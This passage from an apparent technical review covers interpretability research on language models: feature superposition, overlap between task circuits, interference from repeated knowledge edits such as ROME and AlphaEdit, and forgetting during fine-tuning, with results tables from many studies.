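| Overlap between unrelated features | Small for most pairs | Near zero | Near zero for most pairs, close to −1 for a few |
| Overlap once width exceeds the number of features | Disappears | Can remain | Becomes rarer but can remain |
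| Recoverable features per dimension | Above 1 | Above or below 1 | At most 1 |

Features that never occur together have no direct association to pull their directions together, but they can still be connected indirectly through other words. The months stayed arranged in a circle even without occurring together, so researchers who used such features for the first measurement would have to rule out indirect connections. Negative overlap is also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues found that networks short of space place mutually exclusive features opposite each other, but the word-embedding formula also gives negative values for words that occur together less often than chance predicts. The clearest test would use unrelated features that occur together about as often as chance predicts. Training the same network again from different starting weights would help identify accidental overlaps, because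 different pairs of features should then share neurons.

For the second measurement, researchers would need the distribution of overlaps as well as the average. Liu and colleagues found that squared overlaps fall as 1/d, which fits the crowding explanation, but accidents would produce a similar trend. If accidents were the cause, about N²/(4d) of the N²/2 pairs would have a squared overlap of 1, giving an average of 1/(2d). There would be a few complete overlaps instead of the many small ones expected from crowding. Researchers would also need to train networks wide enough to hold every feature separately, which is practical in a toy model but perhaps not in a language model with millions of features.

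The third measurement is what Shi and colleagues call the packing degree, the number of recoverable features per dimension for a given type of readout, set of inputs and permitted error. In one of Prieto and colleagues' word networks, of width 800, a linear readout recovered 522 words at a score of 0.5, and another 4,073 words required a nonlinear readout. That is 0.65 words per dimension with a linear readout and 5.7 in total. The network was therefore crowded, and most of the recoverable words depended on filtering. When the permitted error is small, a linear readout cannot recover many more uncorrelated features of equal variance than the network has dimensions. A linear count far above the width would therefore indicate that the features repeat one another's information.

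The number of features also depends on what counts as one. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the compass direction between pairs of 1,000 US cities. Its city vectors formed a map, and a linear probe explained 98 percent of the variance in the locations of cities left out of the probe's training. When the researchers kept only the map coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent, and when they removed only those coordinates, it fell to 22 percent. The network mainly needed two coordinates, but counting each city as a separate feature would suggest severe crowding.

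Researchers have to estimate a language model's features, and their tools can introduce overlap. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that sparse autoencoders mix features that often occur together, even if the features are not positively correlated. This mixing could make related features appear to overlap more than they do in the language model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may appear to respond to two unrelated concepts when it is responding to one word with two meanings, such as "bank". According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

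## Do different tasks run on the same parts?

A language model that used separate components for arithmetic and grammar could lose one ability and keep the other. If both tasks use the same components, they can interfere with each other unless they use different directions within those components. One of the main disagreements about interference is therefore how much different tasks share components within a trained model.

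Researchers find the circuit for a task by altering components and measuring how much the answer changes. They either ablate a component or patch it, which means replacing its activation with the one from a run on an altered input. Testing every component separately is slow, so attribution methods estimate all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change between the two inputs by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's score changes with that activation.

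### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

Early studies each explained the circuit for a single task, which left open whether other tasks used the same parts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the name task, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ring to" with the name that appears only once. In the colour task, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one.

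Of the 32 attention heads important in either task, 25 were important in both. Some of these heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads copy one of the candidate answers to the output. The circuits differ between detection and copying. In the name task, three inhibition heads reduce the movers' attention to the repeated name, and another head lowers that name's score directly. In the colour task, three different heads give the movers information about which object the question is about.

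The four heads specific to the name circuit were also active in the colour task, but they did not single out the wrong colours, and the model answered only 49.6 percent of the questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 percent, and the movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. So the movers respond similarly to inhibition in both tasks. But the experimenters needed the right answer to identify the wrong colours, so the intervention does not show that the model could have solved the task this way by itself.

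The two tasks were also a favourable case for finding shared components, because both require choosing from a list. A third task, which asks for a year later than a given one, had 18 components in its circuit and shared only three with the name task and four with the colour task. In larger models, the name and colour tasks shared fewer of their ten most important heads, with five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the top ten heads for the name task in GPT-2 XL behaved similarly in the colour task, where they were less important.

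### Six tasks at two levels of detail

Two tasks can share a component because they use the same method or because every task needs that component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* separates these cases by comparing unrelated tasks. It uses six tasks, which are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. It tests five models, which are two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

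For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the top 10 percent of parts by estimated effect. A task's circuit consists of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They ran the procedure on whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and separately on the neurons inside the blocks (roughly 230,000 to 350,000 per model). They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. This measure is unrelated to the overlap between two directions.

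The component circuits of two tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when found with EAP-IG, an attribution method that averages the gradient over several points between the altered and original inputs. In the Gemma models, the overlap ranged from 0.62 to 1, and the circuits for Boolean logic and the name task were identical. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except the two sets of science questions, whose circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

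The researchers then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples per task. The table includes a second attribution method, RelP, which replaces the gradient with a rule for passing each part's contribution back through the layers.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
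| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Ablating the component circuit for addition damages performance on a science quiz about as much as ablating the quiz's own circuit does. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar results. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but they leave out most of the neurons selected on any one example. In the name task, ablating the neuron circuit did not lower accuracy, and neither did ablating a circuit of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers concluded that the features common to the examples represent the sentence template, while those that pick the right name vary between examples.

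Low overlap between neuron circuits does not mean the tasks are independent. In Gemma 2 2B, addition and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 26 to 31 percent of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was ablated. The multiple-choice tasks lost 55 to 72 percent when their own circuits were ablated, and at most about 11 percent when random sets of neurons of the same size were ablated. A few shared neurons may be important to several tasks, or removing neurons in one layer may disturb later neurons that belong to another circuit.

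### Why the level of detail matters

A feed-forward block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. Suppose two tasks each depend on a different random 1 percent of them, or 92 neurons. The tasks would share about one neuron on average, but ablating the whole block would damage both. They would therefore appear to overlap completely in a study of whole blocks and hardly at all in a study of individual neurons.

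The size of the circuits also raises the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 26 feed-forward blocks and 208 attention heads, and the top 10 percent on each example contains 24 components, nearly all of them blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85, however different the tasks are. The high figures for Gemma are therefore partly a result of counting each block as a single part.

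For neurons, by contrast, even a small overlap can exceed chance. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 850 neurons and on average shares 25 of them with another task's circuit, while random sets of the same sizes would share about nine. Some of the excess may arise because important neurons are concentrated in certain layers.

A much larger comparison also found that the most influential neurons differ largely from task to task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and found the 0.1 percent of neurons with the largest estimated effect on each task. On average, these sets overlapped by 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same group and by 3.0 percent for two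 tasks in different groups. Random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.05 percent, so even tasks in different groups share far more of these neurons than expected by chance.

Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from an altered version of the problem being tested. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percent on average for other tasks in the same group, but by 2.5 percent for tasks in different groups. Language was the most separate group, since ablating its neurons lowered accuracy in the other groups by less than 0.5 percent. Social reasoning was less separate, since ablating its neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 percent within the group and 2.0 percent outside it.

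The important neurons for all four groups were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although language also used early ones. These tasks would therefore appear to share much more if compared by whole blocks rather than by neurons. The smaller damage between groups could mean that larger models separate their tasks better, or it could reflect the smaller sets of neurons that Han and colleagues ablated. Testing both model sizes with the same tasks and the same fraction of neurons would distinguish between these explanations.

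Building circuits from features instead of neurons does not necessarily make them better. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the feature circuits for Gemma 2 2B have about 230 parts on average, compared with 2,240 for neuron circuits, but the two kinds are about equally specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit does, and the difference is 28.3 percent of the original accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7 percent for neuron circuits. Feature circuits are only slightly more consistent between examples.

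### How the attribution method changes the circuit

Different attribution methods identify different parts as important for the same task. For the same task in the same model, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP overlap by only 0.23 on average. The circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 under EAP-IG, so changing the method alters the circuit more than changing the task does. At the level of neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by 0.16.

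Part of the disagreement concerns feed-forward blocks, which EAP-IG selects more often in the Gemma models. Component circuits are much less specific than neuron circuits under both methods, so this finding is more reliable than any particular overlap figure. The percentage of parts that two tasks share is hard to interpret without knowing the attribution method, the size of the circuits and the overlap expected by chance.

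Ablation can check attribution, but it also has limits. A component can score highly because it carries information that the task uses, or because removing it disrupts the input to everything downstream. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components under EAP-IG: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the name task. This second head may do a similar job in each task, whereas the feed-forward blocks could perform many different functions.

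The components that only one task uses are not reliably specific to it either. The researchers restricted each circuit to components selected in every example, then separately ablated the components two tasks shared and those only one of them used. For most tasks, ablating the components found only in that task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95 percent of its accuracy when its own components were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25 percent on average.

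### A common core of heads

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studies the role of attention heads in unwanted copying. For example, a prompt that states the capital of Japan before asking for the capital of China makes the model more likely to answer "Tokyo". Zheng and Shi built such prompts for 19 relations, including capitals, colours, parts of objects and kinds of animal. For each relation, they searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 heads whose ablation most favoured the right answer over the copied one. They also searched for a single set of 80 heads using all the relations together.

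On average, each of the 19 relation-specific sets shared about 33 heads with the common set of 80, compared with 6.25 expected by chance. This is better evidence for a common core than the number of common heads that appeared in at least one relation-specific set. That number was 75, but 19 random sets of 80 from the model's 1,024 heads would include about 63 of the common heads.

Ablation supports the same conclusion. Removing a relation's own set of heads raised the right answer's score relative to the copied answer's by 4.72 on average. Removing sets found for other relations in the same semantic family raised it by 3.16, and removing sets from different families raised it by 2.80, about 60 percent of the effect of removing the relation's own set. Removing random heads did not help.

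Ablating the common set also had fewer side effects on ordinary factual questions. Without ablation, the right answer was among the model's top three choices 82.9 percent of the time. This fell to 78.5 percent on average after ablating a relation-specific set, but was 84.1 percent after ablating the common set. Zheng and Shi suggest that searching within one relation also picks up heads the model needs to answer questions about that relation. Ablating the common set did hurt performance on tasks that require following examples in the prompt, where the right answer was in the top ten 61.0 percent of the time, down from 66.9 percent.

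All 19 relations involve the same kind of copying, so this is better evidence that one function handles different content than that different functions share heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, compared less similar inputs in the small model Pythia-410M. They chose eight heads by measuring how the counts of two symbols in strings of repeated symbols affected the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then had the model judge which of two claims was supported by more written reports. Ablating the same eight heads lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. However, both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads might help produce that answer instead of weighing evidence.

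### When the same head changes its role

The same head can also respond to different information when the task changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models prompts that stated whether each of three links in a small graph was present, then asked about one of the links. They computed the average change in early activations when the question switched from link 1 to link 2. Adding this change when the written question asked about link 1, or subtracting it when the question asked about link 2, made the models answer the other question. This worked in both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers.

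Mohapatra and Bassett tracked the same attention heads inside each model while changing one fact at a time. The written question was still about link 1, but the share of the response due to link 2 rose by 79 percentage points at one head in Gemma and by 97 at a later one. The increases in Qwen were 69 and 92 points. Restoring either head's original output undid less than 2 percent of the edit's effect on the answer's score, so the switch did not depend on any single head.

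The effect of a head's output on later heads also depended on the task. For each prompt, the researchers estimated how a later head responds to changes in an earlier one, both with and without the edit. Using the estimate for the current condition instead of the average of the two reduced prediction error by 53.6 percent in Gemma, but by only 5.0 percent in Qwen. So knowing that two tasks use the same pair of heads is not enough to predict how one head will affect the other.

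These heads changed function if their function is to pass on link 1, but not if it is to pass on whichever fact the question is about. In the second case, only their input changed. The increased response to link 2 fits both descriptions, because earlier layers may have already selected the relevant fact.

### Sharing a component without sharing a function

Two tasks can use one attention head without interfering if they use different directions within it. Once the head has chosen which positions to attend to, it applies a matrix M to the information there. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple operations:

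M x = σ₁b₁(a₁ · x) + σ₂b₂(a₂ · x) + …

Each term takes the input x's component along a direction aᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and writes the result along another direction bᵢ. The aᵢ are mutually orthogonal, and so are the bᵢ. Suppose task A uses only the first term and task B only the second. The tasks then share the head without interfering with each other. Ablating the whole head would damage both, but removing the first term would damage only A.

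In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for such terms in attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For each of three tasks, including the name task, they trained a mask to keep as few terms as possible while preserving the model's predictions. A small fraction of the terms was enough. Heads that earlier studies had treated as having one role contained several directions with different effects. But the decomposition produces orthogonal directions for any matrix, so their orthogonality is not evidence that training separated the functions. A function may also use a combination of several terms.

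Two tasks can still conflict within a head even if their outputs use well-separated directions. At each position in the text, a head has only one set of attention weights, which applies to all the information it moves. If one task requires the head to attend to a name and another requires it to attend to a number from the same position, the head has to split its attention weight between them.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs (2026)* compares which attention heads are active and what they output. Whether a task was given as an instruction or as a set of examples, on average 73 percent of its task-related heads were the same, and these shared heads produced the same outputs. Heads shared by different tasks often produced different outputs for each task, so matching outputs are better evidence of a shared function than overlap between lists of heads.

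Tasks can also share a method without sharing many parts. In *Weight Patching (2026)*, six instruction-following tasks divide the work in a similar way, with neurons storing information and carrying out the instruction while attention heads combine and route signals. But the most important heads and neurons overlap little between tasks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters (2026)*, several heads attend to the previous token, and weak evidence suggests that they read from different parts of the activation space, which could let them carry more information than one head. Counting shared components can therefore overestimate shared functions in one model and underestimate them in another.

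### A test of shared functions

A more decisive test would be to look for the directions each task uses inside the shared components, then ablate each task's directions in turn, leaving the rest of each component intact. If each ablation damaged only the task whose directions were removed, the tasks would share components but not functions. If either ablation damaged both tasks, researchers would still have to find out whether the tasks use the same information or different information along overlapping directions.

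Patching could distinguish these cases. Suppose a head appears to carry "the answer is the second item" in both the name task and the colour task. If the tasks share this function, copying that part of the head's output from one task to the other should make the model choose the second item there too. If the patch only reduces accuracy, or changes the answer in an unrelated way, they probably don't share it. Mohapatra and Bassett propose comparing features in a similar way to determine whether a shared head uses different features in each task or the same features with different effects later in the network.

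Both tests would need controls for the problems that affect circuit overlap. Ablating random directions of the same number and strength would show how much damage any ablation causes, and comparing directions found from different examples of one task would show how much they normally vary. The researchers would have to choose the directions on one set of examples and test them on another, using at least two attribution methods. Running the tests on models of several sizes would show whether greater width lets tasks use more separate directions inside the same components.

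Tasks that use separate directions might still interfere when they run together, because a later nonlinear operation can mix their signals. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's accuracy on inputs that require both tasks with its accuracy on inputs of similar length and difficulty that require only one. If accuracy fell only when both tasks were active, and restoring the separate signals in a shared component removed the loss, that component would be a source of interference and not just a part that both tasks need.

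## What happens to other functions when a shared part is changed?

Two functions that use different directions in a shared component may not interfere with each other while the network runs, but changing the component's weights can still alter both. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named this problem catastrophic interference in 1989, after a small network that had learned one set of addition facts lost them while learning another. It can also happen when engineers correct a fact in a language model or train the model further.

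### How one correction reaches other facts

Each feed-forward block ends with a weight matrix W, which turns the block's neuron activations into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Researchers who edit models treat W as a memory that maps a key k to a value v = Wk. The key encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the Eiffel Tower is located in", and the value encodes the answer, "Paris".

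Suppose an engineer wants the key k₁ to return a new value, and let δ be the new value minus the current one. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

W′ = W + δk₁ᵀ / (k₁ · k₁)

The added matrix has rank one, because every row is a multiple of k₁. Multiplying it by k₁ gives exactly δ, as intended. But every other key passes through the same matrix, and for a key k₂ the output becomes

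W′k₂ = Wk₂ + δ(k₁ · k₂) / (k₁ · k₁)

If both keys have length 1, the factor multiplying δ is their overlap. An edit therefore leaves a second fact unchanged only if the two keys are orthogonal. With an overlap of 0.05, the second fact's value changes by 5 percent of the edit's size.

A shift of 5 percent is unlikely to change an answer, but the shifts from successive edits add up. Suppose a thousand edits of equal size each have an overlap of 0.05 in absolute value with the second fact. If the signs are random, the output for the second fact shifts by about 0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.6 times the size of one edit. If all the overlaps have the same sign and all the edits push the output in the same direction, it shifts by 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 times the size of one edit.

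Every edit to W remains in place and acts on k₂ whenever k₂ is used, even if the edited facts are so obscure that no text mentions two of them together. Rarity therefore doesn't reduce interference through the weights. It does reduce cross-talk between activations, because inactive features add nothing to it. For random keys in d = 12,288 dimensions, the disturbance after n edits is about √(n/d) times the size of one edit. This factor is 0.29 after a thousand edits and 1 after 12,288.

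Training on all the facts together can avoid much of this damage, because an update that weakens recall of an old fact raises the loss on that fact, and later updates repair it. Damage from a separate edit isn't corrected this way unless the editing method accounts for the old facts.

### Why repeated editing fails

ROME, a widely used editing method from 2022, does take them into account to some extent. It finds the update that gives the new answer exactly while changing the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible. To do this, it uses a matrix C, the sum of kkᵀ over many keys from ordinary text, and the overlap in the formula becomes

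p(k₁, k₂) = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁

The inverse of C gives less weight to directions that many keys use. This is the same as measuring overlap after whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended this calculation to a series of edits. The total disturbance to an original fact is the sum, over all edits, of each edit's δ multiplied by its coefficient p. Edited facts are disturbed in the same way, but only by later edits, so the earliest edits are the most exposed. Every edit has a nonzero δ, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct, so interference disappears only if the coefficients are zero.

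Hu and colleagues computed the coefficient for every pair of 128 facts that 11 models all completed correctly. The models came from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and had up to 13 billion parameters. Every layer of every model had nonzero coefficients between different facts. Most were close to zero, with a long tail of large ones. Within a family, larger models usually had more coefficients near zero.

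In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs of facts had a coefficient of 1.00, while the next largest was 0.13. One pair was the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing that layer to make Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would do the same for Bukovsky.

Spelling is a simpler explanation for these coefficients than the close relationships between facts that Hu and colleagues propose. In all seven pairs, the subjects end in the same letters or digits, as "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" do. Hu and colleagues recorded each key at the subject's last token. GPT-J's first feed-forward block receives only that token's embedding, because it runs in parallel with the attention heads that would bring in the rest of the name. Two subjects with the same last token therefore have identical keys in that block. Editing methods usually change middle layers, where the keys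 also reflect the earlier words.

Hu and colleagues applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J and tracked its confidence in unrelated facts. Confidence fell gradually as the edits accumulated, until the model no longer gave the right answers. They conclude that overlap is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, and that the interference grows linearly with the number of edits. But linear growth requires the disturbances to keep pointing the same way, and the total of unrelated disturbances would grow only as the square root of the number of edits. Hu and colleagues also did not check whether the model forgot the facts with the largest coefficients first, which would have tied the forgetting more closely to overlap.

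### Editing along unused directions

If the keys of stored facts leave some directions unused, an editor can avoid disturbing those facts by changing W only along those directions. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) based an editing method, *AlphaEdit*, on this idea. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, find the directions in which these keys have almost no extent, and build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector along those directions. They then replace each update Δ with ΔP. If a stored key k has no part along the unused directions, Pk = 0, so the update doesn't change its value.

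A small example shows both the benefit and the cost. A stored fact has the key (1, 0), so the second axis is unused. The fact to be edited has the key (0.8, 0.6), and a third fact, which the editor's list omits, has the key (0, 1). The table gives each value's movement as a multiple of the edit's size:

| Fact | Key | Ordinary rank-one edit | Edit confined to the unused axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 |
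| Stored and listed | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stored but not listed | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1.67 |

The confined edit leaves the listed fact unchanged. But it can use only the edited key's component along the free axis, which is 0.6, so it has to make a larger change there, and the unlisted fact moves almost three times as far as before. If the edited key had no component along the free axis, the method could not change the edited fact.

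In a real model, 100,000 keys can extend at least slightly in every direction, since there are far more keys than dimensions. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in the keys' matrix is below 0.01, so the protection is approximate. They compute P once and, during a series of edits, also penalise changes that would alter the outputs for previously edited keys.

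The main test made 2,000 edits in sequence, in batches of 100. The edits came from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements, so the model could not have already learned the answers. The table compares AlphaEdit with ROME and with MEMIT, a method that edits many facts at once. Neighbouring facts are facts about similar subjects that the edits should not have changed.

| Model | Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts still right |
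|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | No edits | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 57.5% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of the three, but Llama 3 still loses about 22 points on neighbouring facts when edited with it. The keys of these facts are the most likely to overlap with those of the edited facts, and many of these neighbouring facts may be missing from the list of 100,000. The damage from MEMIT also varies greatly between models. After the same number of edits, MEMIT still worked on GPT-J but had lost about a third of its edits on Llama 3.

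Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the CounterFact experiment and obtained nearly the same figures for these three measures. On five newer or smaller models, the advantage was uneven. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, 91.7 percent of edits succeeded, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 85 to 60 percent. They attribute this to the method's assumptions about how a model arranges its layers and splits names into tokens. If the editor reads the key in the wrong place, P protects the wrong directions.

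They also extended the series to 10,000 edits, testing the model after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also worsened the models' reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and refusal behaviour, although none of the edits concerned these abilities. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the unused space is finite and that P comes from a fixed sample of facts. Each edit with an independent key uses up part of that space, so if it has f dimensions, at most f such edits can be made without any of them disturbing another. As of June 2026, AlphaEdit could therefore make a few thousand corrections to the models it was designed for, but repeated editing still had a limit.

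### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Ordinary training also changes W through rank-one updates. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, show that one training step on a new fact with key k₁ adds approximately

η(u − ū)k₁ᵀ

where η is the learning rate, u is the output direction of the correct answer, and ū is the average output direction of all the answers, weighted by the probability the model currently gives them. The effect on a stored fact is again proportional to the overlap between the two keys. The model forgets the stored fact when the accumulated disturbance exceeds the lead of the right answer over its closest competitor.

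In their basic experiment, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, such as the countries of little-known places, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these reached 93 percent while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so learning the format did not cause the drop. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 11 to 12 points lower than when they were trained on known facts alone.

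To vary the overlap, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate groups had names with one or two pieces replaced by pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured the average overlap between each group's representations and those of real cities, after scaling them all to length 1. They then trained on 10,000 facts from each group:

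| Names of the invented places | Overlap with real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more overlap there was before training, the more the model forgot. With a million new facts, it lost 39 points when the facts used name-like places, but it never lost more than 4 when they used identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple shortage of storage cannot explain the difference.

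The formula predicts the order better than the amounts, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that it predicts the order. Under the formula, the variance of the disturbance should grow with the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the stored one. With the measured overlaps, this product is at least 20 times larger for a million identifiers than for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. One possible reason is that much of the measured overlap comes from a component that all the keys share. The updates' effect along that component depends on the average change in the answers, which is small when the new places are spread evenly over many countries. Removing the shared component before measuring overlap would test this. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but the representations of known cities drifted by about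 11 percent with name-like places and 5 percent with identifiers.

The answer's initial lead also matters, as the formula implies. Accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had answered correctly under only some prompts, compared with 13 points on facts it had answered correctly under all prompts. In a test closer to normal practice, with 15,000 examples of instructions and replies, accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below its starting level.

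Limiting the size of the weight changes did little to prevent forgetting. In the basic experiment, accuracy on known facts ended at 78 percent after ordinary training and at 81 percent with a penalty on the distance the weights moved. A penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities raised it to 91 percent, with almost no loss in learning the new facts. The derivation suggests that this is because the weight penalty depends only on the size of a change, regardless of whether it overlaps with stored keys, while the output penalty applies directly to the disturbance.

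### Related concepts learned together

Related material can also interfere when a model learns it all at the same time. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, took facts about 1,000 everyday concepts, such as what a dog can do, and gave the concepts invented names so that the models could not already know them. They trained each test concept together with the 100 concepts whose facts were most similar, the 100 in the middle of the ranking, or the 100 least similar, then measured the probability that the model gave to the right answers:

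| Model | Most related | Moderately related | Least related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 57.5% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 75.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.7% | 82.8% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 84.6% | 88.9% |

The gap remained in a control where the related concepts had no words in common. The circuits of related concepts also shared more connections, which fits the idea that they compete for the same parts.

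For the 8-billion-parameter model, the table shows a harder version of the test that used only the 20 most, middle or least related concepts. With groups of 100, the model scored between 85 and 87 percent in all three conditions. The gap between conditions opened early in training and then narrowed, so related concepts mainly slow learning in a model of this size. Joint training lets a model repair damage as it goes, which may be why it loses less than when it learns new facts after the old ones.

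Learning one kind of fact first can help a model learn a related kind. Yao and colleagues found that models learned synonyms and antonyms better if they had first learned which categories the concepts belonged to. The benefit varied widely between pairs of fact types and often depended on which type came first.

A model can also forget facts when it trains on material that has little to do with them. In another experiment, GPT-2 Large learned recent real-world facts and then trained on invented biographies, after which it answered only 1.9 percent of the questions about the earlier facts correctly. Mixing in a random 10 percent of the old material kept accuracy at 61 percent. Choosing material about the concepts with the most densely connected circuits instead raised this to 69 percent. The model may favor newly learned answers only slightly over the alternatives, so even weak interference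 could change its responses.

### Protecting the parts that two tasks share

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, studied how training on one task harms others, looking at whole tasks. They fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering or English–French translation, using two datasets for each task. For every dataset, they used attribution to find the 400 most important connections. They then compared the number of these connections that two tasks shared with the harm that training on one task did to the other.

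Li and colleagues report that damage to the second task rises with the number of shared connections in all four models. The 24 pairs of different tasks in their published results support this less well. The correlation is about 0.55 in Qwen2 0.5B and 0.26 in Llama 3.2 1B, but about zero in GPT-2 Small and −0.28 in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 7B, the largest loss, 88 percent, occurred in a pair of tasks that shared 3.5 percent of their important connections, while a pair that shared 47 percent had a loss of 2 percent.

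An intervention provides better evidence than these correlations. Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared, trained the rest of the model on the first task, and tested it on the second. In all nine combinations they tried, the second task did better than after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Gain from freezing shared components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Translation | Question answering | 3.5% |
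| Llama 3.2 1B | Question answering | Translation | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sentiment | Translation | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sentiment | Question answering | 41.9% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Question answering | Translation | 84.3% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Translation | Question answering | 44.5% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Translation | Sentiment | 2.1% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Sentiment | Question answering | 83.8% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Sentiment | Translation | 78.0% |

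These gains are relative to the damaged score, so a large percentage gain can restore little of the original score. If a task has lost 90 percent of its score, a 42 percent gain raises it from 10 to about 14 percent of the original. Training Llama 3.2 1B on sentiment lowered its question-answering scores by 53 to 90 percent, so freezing recovered only a small part of that loss.

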